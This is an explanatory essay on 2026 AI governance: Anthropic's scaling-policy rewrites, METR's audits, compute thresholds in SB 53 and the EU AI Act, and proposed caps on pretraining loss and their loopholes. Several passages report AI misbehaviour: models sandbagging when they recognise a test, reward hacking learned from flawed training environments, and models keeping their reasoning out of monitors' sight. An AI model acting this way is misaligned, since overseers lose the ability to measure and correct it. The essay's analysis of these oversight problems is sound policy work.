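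Even a unanimous "unlikely" is weak evidence that a model has not crossed a threshold. If all 16 employees thought there was a 25 per cent chance that the model could do the job, they would all answer "unlikely", and the result would be zero out of 16. The sample was also small. If a tenth of all the company's researchers believed the model was ready, a random group of 16 would still have about a 19 per cent chance of including none of them.

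In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, drawing partly on a staff survey. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument and found that the survey provided little evidence because of its size, wording and coarse questions (METR, 2026). Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone.

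### The incentive to test weakly

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to get the best performance out of a model. Developers have a strong incentive to do this on a capability benchmark such as SWE-bench, because a high score attracts customers. But on a test for a dangerous capability, a high score leads to expensive safeguards and perhaps a delay, so the developer benefits from weak elicitation.

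Suppose a developer tries a model with five scaffolds, and it solves 31, 38, 44, 47 and 56 per cent of the tasks. In a launch post, the developer would quote 56. If the same tasks served as a safety test with a threshold of 50 per cent, a developer who stopped after the fourth scaffold could accurately report that the model had stayed below it. This is the reverse of the best-of-27 problem from Chatbot Arena, except that nobody outside the company would expect to see attempts it never made.

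One of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 measured how much the model could speed up a piece of code, with a threshold of 300 times. The model achieved 427 times with an experimental scaffold, more than double its result with the standard one, which must therefore have been below the threshold. Anthropic published the higher figure, apparently against its own interest, and still concluded that the model had not crossed the broader threshold for research.

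Developers have some reasons to test thoroughly. They want to know what their models can do, which is partly why OpenAI paid to have SWE-bench cleaned up. If a safety test misses a skill that customers want, such as programming, the customers will soon find it. They are less likely to reveal a missed weapons skill, since no honest customer will advertise one. A model might also hold back during a test, especially if it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic looked for such behavior in 1,000 test transcripts from Opus 4.6 and earlier snapshots of it and found no explicit case, but warned that the check could miss subtle ones.

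Anthropic's first policy used fixed numbers to limit weak testing. Testers had to devote 1 per cent of computing power to elicitation and leave a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level. In October 2024 the company replaced these numbers with a general duty to match the effort expected of potential attackers and to estimate informally how much further progress would add. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not support a precise buffer. The new duty reflects the threat more closely, because an attacker will not stop at 1 per cent. But it is harder to check, because the effort to expect from attackers is a matter of opinion, whereas an outsider with access to the records could have quickly verified the old figure.

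### The rewrite of February 2026

Less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had still described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow those recommendations unilaterally. For models that could automate AI research, for example, it recommends security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, while Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious research projects on security.

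Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals in place of the old promise. It describes these goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, and it grades its own progress. It also publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Ambiguous test results had made a weak case for action by other companies or governments, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, and no company could provide some of the safeguards for the higher safety levels alone. The research organisation RAND had judged its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

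These reasons rest on an argument about rivals. Suppose a careful and a careless developer each have half the market, and the risk per use is 1 for the careful developer's model and 4 for the other. The average risk is 2.5. If the careful developer pauses and all its customers switch to the other, the average rises to 4. If its customers wait instead, total risk falls by a fifth. The case for carrying on therefore depends on how many customers would switch. It also depends on whether the careful developer's progress spurs its rivals to go faster, which the example leaves out. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

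Critics thought the company had abandoned the policy just as it began to constrain it. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, had objected to the survey for Opus 4.6. He believed the original commitments would probably have required the company to pause development. This criticism has force. Ambiguity about how dangerous a model is was a reason to drop the promise to stop unless safeguards are adequate, but such a promise also matters most when the danger is unclear.

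| Date | Change to the policy |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | General requirements replace the fixed elicitation effort and buffer; full assessments at least every six months of accumulated improvements instead of three |
| March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Full rewrite, with plans for the company separated from recommendations for the industry |
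| April 2026 | Anthropic's oversight trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | Narrower definition of the AI research threshold; at least 200 employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance, see the complete Risk Reports |

*Selected changes. Source: Anthropic.*

The policy no longer contains the fixed quantities or the unconditional promise to pause, though the revisions of March 2025 and April 2026 did not weaken it.

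### Promises that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to lower its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

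Unlike OpenAI, which starts with a requirement and allows an exception, Anthropic now accepts a duty to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

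Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says only that it would then "strongly consider" a pause. OpenAI's clause does set a minimum, but it depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could satisfy the comparison with very weak safeguards, and only its own judgement about overall risk would prevent this. Both promises are also hard for outsiders to enforce, because each depends on the company's own assessment of what its competitors are doing.

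### Just under two

In its July 2026 revision, Anthropic defined the AI research threshold in two ways. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI capabilities are improving at twice the earlier rate, research automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

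The revision settled how the threshold applies when AI speeds up research while other factors slow it down. Suppose progress was once 10 points a year and is now 12, but would be only 6 without AI. AI has doubled the current pace, but progress is only 1.2 times as fast as before, so the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic argued that in such a case the trend might continue instead of accelerating. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

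Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

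The uncertainty was far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. METR then estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving in October, and found that scores on a combined benchmark index were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Whoever chooses the method can therefore decide whether a threshold of exactly two is met, much as English ambulance trusts could choose which calls counted as life-threatening.

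Crossing the threshold used to oblige Anthropic to stop, whatever its rivals did. Under the rewritten policy, it subjects Anthropic to conditional duties to delay, and requires an outside review if the Risk Report is heavily redacted. METR was already carrying out a review when the question arose. Anthropic therefore had less to gain from a figure below two than under the old policy, but the threshold also restrained it less.

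### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers, held about fifteen interviews there and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

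Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

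The February report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published. METR did not assess whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's October assessment. Pip White, who heads the company's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December in a letter titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White declined to provide the unredacted text or the omitted information, even to the committee, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

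The secrecy has a safety reason as well as a commercial one, because publishing a faster way to improve models could help every developer move faster. But the developer decides what counts as too sensitive, and it benefits when embarrassing evidence counts. METR had some protection against this because it controlled its own conclusions and could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

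METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work, so unlike the Gujarat auditors, it did not depend on the audited company for fees. It does depend on developers for access, and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

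### When a promise becomes a legal duty

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

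SB 53 does not set the capability thresholds or specify the safeguards, so a developer is bound largely by what it has promised. Suppose two companies each test a new model for five weeks. One has promised eight weeks of testing by an outside team, and the other has promised "appropriate testing before release". Only the first has broken the law, and a legal adviser would tell both to use the vaguer wording next time. Soviet factory directors similarly avoided exceeding the plan by much, because higher output could lead to a higher target the next year.

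The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives developers less freedom in setting their own thresholds. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to define measurable levels of risk and justify the level they accept. They also agree to leave a safety margin in case their tests don't bring out a model's full capabilities, and to test about as hard as a likely attacker would. They must give their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office, where officials can object to vague ones. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines.

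There is no good evidence yet that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. Anthropic removed its fixed elicitation figures in 2024, before the law existed, and none of its stated reasons for the 2026 rewrite concerned legal liability. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A company that separates the two this way can publish ambitious goals without necessarily making them enforceable. It still can't lie about those goals, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

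Public grading rewards detail, as when the Future of Life Institute's experts gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade in its domain. But a good grade is a weaker incentive than the risk of a lawsuit. The more reliable remedy is for someone other than the developer to decide whether a framework is good enough. Anthropic's own policy proposes that third parties determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are adequate, with auditors and standards bodies doing some of this work until governments take it on.

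### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He explained in an essay, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects.

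Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9 per cent that day. One day's price is not enough to tell what investors thought of the delay, but the rise gives no support to the idea that a company's shares always fall when it acts cautiously.

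The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate how long Anthropic's postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) considers this slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic continues its research while it waits, and the later training run can benefit from what it learns.

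Another of Anthropic's measures could have a larger effect. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that improves later ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they share its assumptions and do not confirm each other.

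Two or three days is a poor measure of the postponement's value if Anthropic uses the six weeks well. The postponement's stated purpose was to make the next model safer and harder to steal, and a forecast of when capabilities arrive does not measure those improvements. Outsiders have no good way to measure them either. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, but in his announcement he did not specify a test result or level of security that would satisfy him.

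The delay also did not follow from a published threshold. Anthropic presented it as a voluntary step, and its policy allows such pauses without requiring them. In 2026 the company therefore did roughly what its original policy had promised, holding back a model until its safeguards improved, even though it had already dropped the unconditional promise to do so. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, had told Fortune (2026) in September that earlier slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

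Amodei wants the law to block the training or release of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models, but expects disputes over which models are dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is still too weak to settle them. He would rather slow development mainly by limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

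## Limits set by one number: training compute and pretraining loss

Lifland wants to limit the computing power that companies use for research. Lawmakers already set thresholds for a narrower quantity, the computing power (or compute) used to train a single model. They measure it in arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers. The European Union places extra duties on developers that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is 10^26.

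### Duties on either side of the line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold.

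California's SB 53 applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The company must publish a report when it releases such a model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. It must also publish a safety framework if its annual revenue is above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

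Legislators wanted a proxy for dangerous ability, and the preamble to the AI Act describes compute as one of the relevant approximations of what a model can do. For years, larger training runs had generally produced more capable models. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, whereas a test needs a finished model. The developer can't lower the compute figure through half-hearted effort, as it can lower a score on a test for dangerous capabilities. A high compute threshold also exempts universities and small companies.

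The usual estimate of pretraining compute is six operations for each parameter and each token. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.) For every token, the program performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs

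6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

That is more than twice the European threshold but less than a quarter of the Californian one. Both laws also count later stages such as reinforcement learning, so the developer would have to add the operations used there. It could use another 7.6 × 10^25 operations on those stages before reaching California's threshold.

### How a fixed line ages

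Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. To measure this, researchers need a scale on which to compare old and new models, even though most tests are too hard for the old ones or too easy for the new. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores that 179 models had earned on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumed that the model's score would be

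1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit more capable should score 73 per cent. Fitting capability, difficulty and slope to real scores lets researchers compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as Arena does with chatbots that were never matched against each other. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

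A single number leaves out differences between models. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their place on the scale predicted, and several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continued, an ability that needed 10^26 training operations when a legislature set its threshold would need 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. The requirement would fall below the European threshold after about 15 months. These figures are not a reliable timetable, because the estimate is an average over past models and some improvements may work only at certain scales. Even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, the same ability would need a ninth of the compute after two years.

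Legislators could lower the line every year to keep up. The Commission can amend the European figure, and California's technology department must recommend changes to the state's definitions each year from 2027. But a line that fell sixfold a year would be below 5 × 10^23 after three years, and would then cover many small developers whose models could do only what the leading models had done three years earlier. That makes a falling line the wrong correction if the aim is to watch the most capable models, but the right one if the aim is to watch every model that could help someone make a weapon, in which case the number of developers to supervise will grow.

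### Most Claude models were under 10^26

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many had taken far fewer, and that outsiders usually overestimate the figure.

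Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments and for generating training data. California's definition covers the original training run and later changes to the model, but it does not mention earlier experiments. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on experiments and then 2 × 10^25 on the model it releases, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, but only the second figure clearly counts towards the threshold. Kaplan expects that a company could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research.

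None of this shows that Anthropic tried to stay under the threshold. Compute is expensive, so developers have good reason to use less of it even without a law. If many developers' runs ended just short of 10^26 after SB 53 passed, and earlier runs had not clustered there, the law would be the likely cause. Inspectors detected manipulated ambulance response times from a similar abrupt change in the data at eight minutes. Internal records would be evidence of avoidance if they showed that staff planned a larger run and cut it back on legal advice. A developer might also stay below the threshold by accepting a worse or more expensive model, or by dividing one training run between two models that are separate only on paper.

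Anthropic's known conduct suggests that it was not trying to avoid the threshold. Its models are far below the threshold rather than just under it, and according to 机器之心 the company has been calling since June 2026 for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25. A sceptic could reply that the change would require little of Anthropic, which already publishes a compliance framework, and might place new duties on its rivals. That would be a reason to doubt Anthropic's generosity, but not evidence that it was avoiding the threshold.

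### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued for tracking a different number, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 50 per cent and 0.11 for 90 per cent. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens in a large body of text, and lower is better.

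Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.904 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, which means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pretraining loss sums up a broad range of abilities in one figure, and it keeps falling after models have reached top scores on ordinary benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they might use it as an early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

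He expected "further transformative capabilities" once loss fell to between 0.68 and 0.70, though he did not know what they would be. OpenAI's best unreleased model was already at 0.732. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss had been falling by 0.156 a year since February 2026, up from 0.022 a year previously. At the recent rate, loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the old rate, reaching that range would have taken between one and a half and two and a half years.

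The data have weaknesses. OpenAI measured loss on a small sample of its own code, which other companies do not have. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's measurement method caused the sudden change of slope, though the blog's author doubts this.

Comparing companies is harder still, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict the same 100 words equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one developer splits the text into 100 tokens and the other into 150, the models' average losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8, and the second model looks much closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of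 words or characters removes the difference, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that such an adjustment was easy.

The proposal prompted Anthropic to publish its own loss figures for every generation of Claude less than two weeks later, which Kaplan described as "responding in kind". Developers rarely reveal such data because it shows competitors how good their methods are.

### A cap that would have stopped the wrong model

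Kaplan agreed with Pachocki that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight, and he called loss an excellent research tool. But he objected to using it as a limit, first because it does not reflect anything a model learns in reinforcement learning.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
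| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

*OpenAI models. Capability is the score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Source: 机器之心, reporting Kaplan's figures.*

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3's capability score is 22 points higher because OpenAI gave it much more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A rule against any model with a loss below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on the company's own measure, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

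Anthropic built the index behind the capability scores, so they are not neutral measurements. A reference page titled *Epoch AI* explains that the index draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's public ones. But outside evidence supports the main point. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though GPT-5.2 was clearly the far better model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning. Those three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reward correct ones, so the gains may be smaller in other areas.

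A defender of the cap could reply that pretraining loss measures how capable a model might become with further training. GPT-4.5 might have outperformed o3 if it had received as much reinforcement learning, so stopping GPT-4.5 would have been reasonable. This argument works only if the gains from further training reach a limit when the pretrained model stays the same.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much capability can improve without a fall in pretraining loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with equal loss, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 per cent. If leading developers' models behave the same way, which Ivanov is unsure of, a limit on pretraining loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The estimate also comes from a period without such a limit, and a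 company that could no longer improve its pretraining would probably move people and compute to the later stages of training.

A lower loss does not even guarantee more accurate predictions of the text itself, because loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Suppose one model always ranks the right token first, with a probability of 60 per cent, which gives a loss of 0.51. A second model gives the right token a probability of 99 per cent nine times out of ten, but the tenth time it gives that token 30 per cent and a wrong one 70 per cent. Its loss is only 0.13, although it makes a mistake that the first model avoids. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves in general that choosing by perplexity will not always select the more accurate model. This matters less for comparisons over several years, because accuracy and confidence have usually improved together over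 such periods.

### The model that never writes Z

Like a test for dangerous capabilities, a limit on how low a model's loss may go gives developers a reason to make their models look worse than they are. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, describes a hypothetical model that can never output the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it assigns zero probability to every token that contains a Z. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes the model's average loss infinite, so it would comply with any such limit.

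A less extreme version would be harder to spot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one token in 1,000 contains a Z and the model gives each such token a probability of 10^−20. The loss on each would be about 46, which would add roughly 0.046 to the average loss. At the recent rate of progress, that increase would hide more than three months of improvement.

Kaplan's second objection was that less crude, ordinary technical choices can raise the loss while leaving the finished model just as good. In the last part of pretraining, for example, developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model, which lowers its loss. A developer could change that schedule and let reinforcement learning make up the difference. It could also train the model for some goal other than predicting the next token. Customers do not pay for low loss, so making it worse costs almost nothing. A company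 that wanted to look worse on a capability index, by contrast, would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

The second half of that argument holds only for models that customers use. A company can keep its best model for its own research, as both OpenAI and Anthropic were doing in late 2026. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. Because customers don't use such an internal model, the developer would lose nothing in the market by testing it weakly.

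Commentators disagree somewhat about how easy loss is to manipulate. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that a developer could surely raise a model's loss with only trivial harm to the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim replied that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy, but that most other plausible measures would be easier to distort than loss. Larsen and colleagues similarly consider a loss limit less open to manipulation than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because the limit at least involves a number.

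They think competent auditors could catch obvious tricks by reading the training code and data. The auditors could also give a model a little extra training and see whether its loss suddenly drops. But some cases would remain unclear even to an honest auditor. For example, a company might change how it divides text into tokens for good technical reasons, and the change might happen to raise its loss.

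### Pushing effort into reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third objection resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of the worker with two tasks. If a rule limits only pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the rule does not limit. They might pretrain smaller models with less compute and train them much more afterwards, or even move some next-token prediction into the later stage, where nobody would count it.

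He thinks this could make models less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, artificial settings in which models attempt tasks for reward. A flaw in one can teach a model to chase its score, and Anthropic has linked some recent incidents to faulty environments. In his experience, larger pretrained models learn good behaviour more broadly. He cited an automated audit of four models, in which a lower score means less misbehaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 with 3.10, Opus 5.5 with 2.79 and Fable 5.2 with 2.67.

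Four models from one company cannot settle the question. Kaplan himself points out that Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. The scores also compare larger and smaller models after similar training, so they do not test the objection, which is about what happens when a developer greatly increases reinforcement learning.

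OpenAI worries more about the opposite risk. A model with lower loss can do more of its thinking without writing it down, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI has found this pattern, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when told to. He expects monitors to improve along with the models they watch. Neither company has published an experiment comparing the two risks.

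### Supporting a flawed limit

Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms and add another. While a cap is in force, researchers would keep discovering better training methods without using them in large pretraining runs. A company that broke the cap, or waited until it was lifted, could use those methods to catch up very quickly. Someone could also steal them. Larsen and colleagues also think that current pretrained models may already be good enough that later training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could help build smarter systems despite the cap.

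Larsen and colleagues would still support the cap. A temporary delay gives people more time to make AI safe, and it does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs that benefit. Regulators could also lift the cap gradually, or never. If the cap is incomplete, that is a reason to add further limits, and companies that had accepted one shared rule might accept a second more readily. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice the worst manipulation and amend the rule.

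This support depends on a reasonable third party deciding whether developers have kept to the limit, and Pachocki did not say who that would be. It also assumes that a weak rule would lead to stronger ones. Companies could instead cite the first rule as a reason not to adopt a second, which Larsen and colleagues mention but consider less likely. The history of safety frameworks gives some reason to take this danger more seriously, since Anthropic's early promises did not become binding limits for the industry, and the company later withdrew its own.

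### Measuring several things, or measuring the research

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track other measures beside it, including a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitors, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of that work humans still oversee. A developer that raised its loss artificially would still have to explain a high capability score. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that the evaluators can reach unreleased models.

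AI's contribution to research on its successors is the measure closest to the danger both companies describe, but it is also the least settled. METR's estimate of the speed of progress at Anthropic depended heavily on the method. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research have become harder to test. Lorica (2026) nevertheless argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the work deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

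Another option is to limit the compute used for research, without judging the resulting models. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job that runs on its chips, with the person responsible, the time and the data used. The company would classify each job by whether it helps improve AI capabilities, and publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks. In their illustration, a company that now uses about two thirds of its compute to improve capabilities would cut that to 20 per cent and use about half to serve customers. An outside auditor would check the logs, and the company would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. Unlike a cap on loss, this limit would also slow the discovery of new methods, because researchers need compute to test them.

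The obvious way to cheat is to relabel the work. A team that studies how models learn could call its project safety research and pass the results to the people who train the next model. A company could also run experiments on chips that do not appear in its logs. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic scheme could not withstand determined cheating, but they estimate that extra checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

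In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to make relabelling harder by counting doubtful cases as capabilities work. The most robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but then a company could not use its spare compute for safety research without breaking the limit. They chose a narrower definition, which is easier to exploit but allows that research.

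A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities work would also become less effective over time. If a company cut that share from 64 to 20 per cent and then bought enough chips to have 3.2 times as much compute, it would be using as much compute for capabilities work as before. A limit on the total amount would avoid this, though better methods would still let researchers learn more from each experiment.
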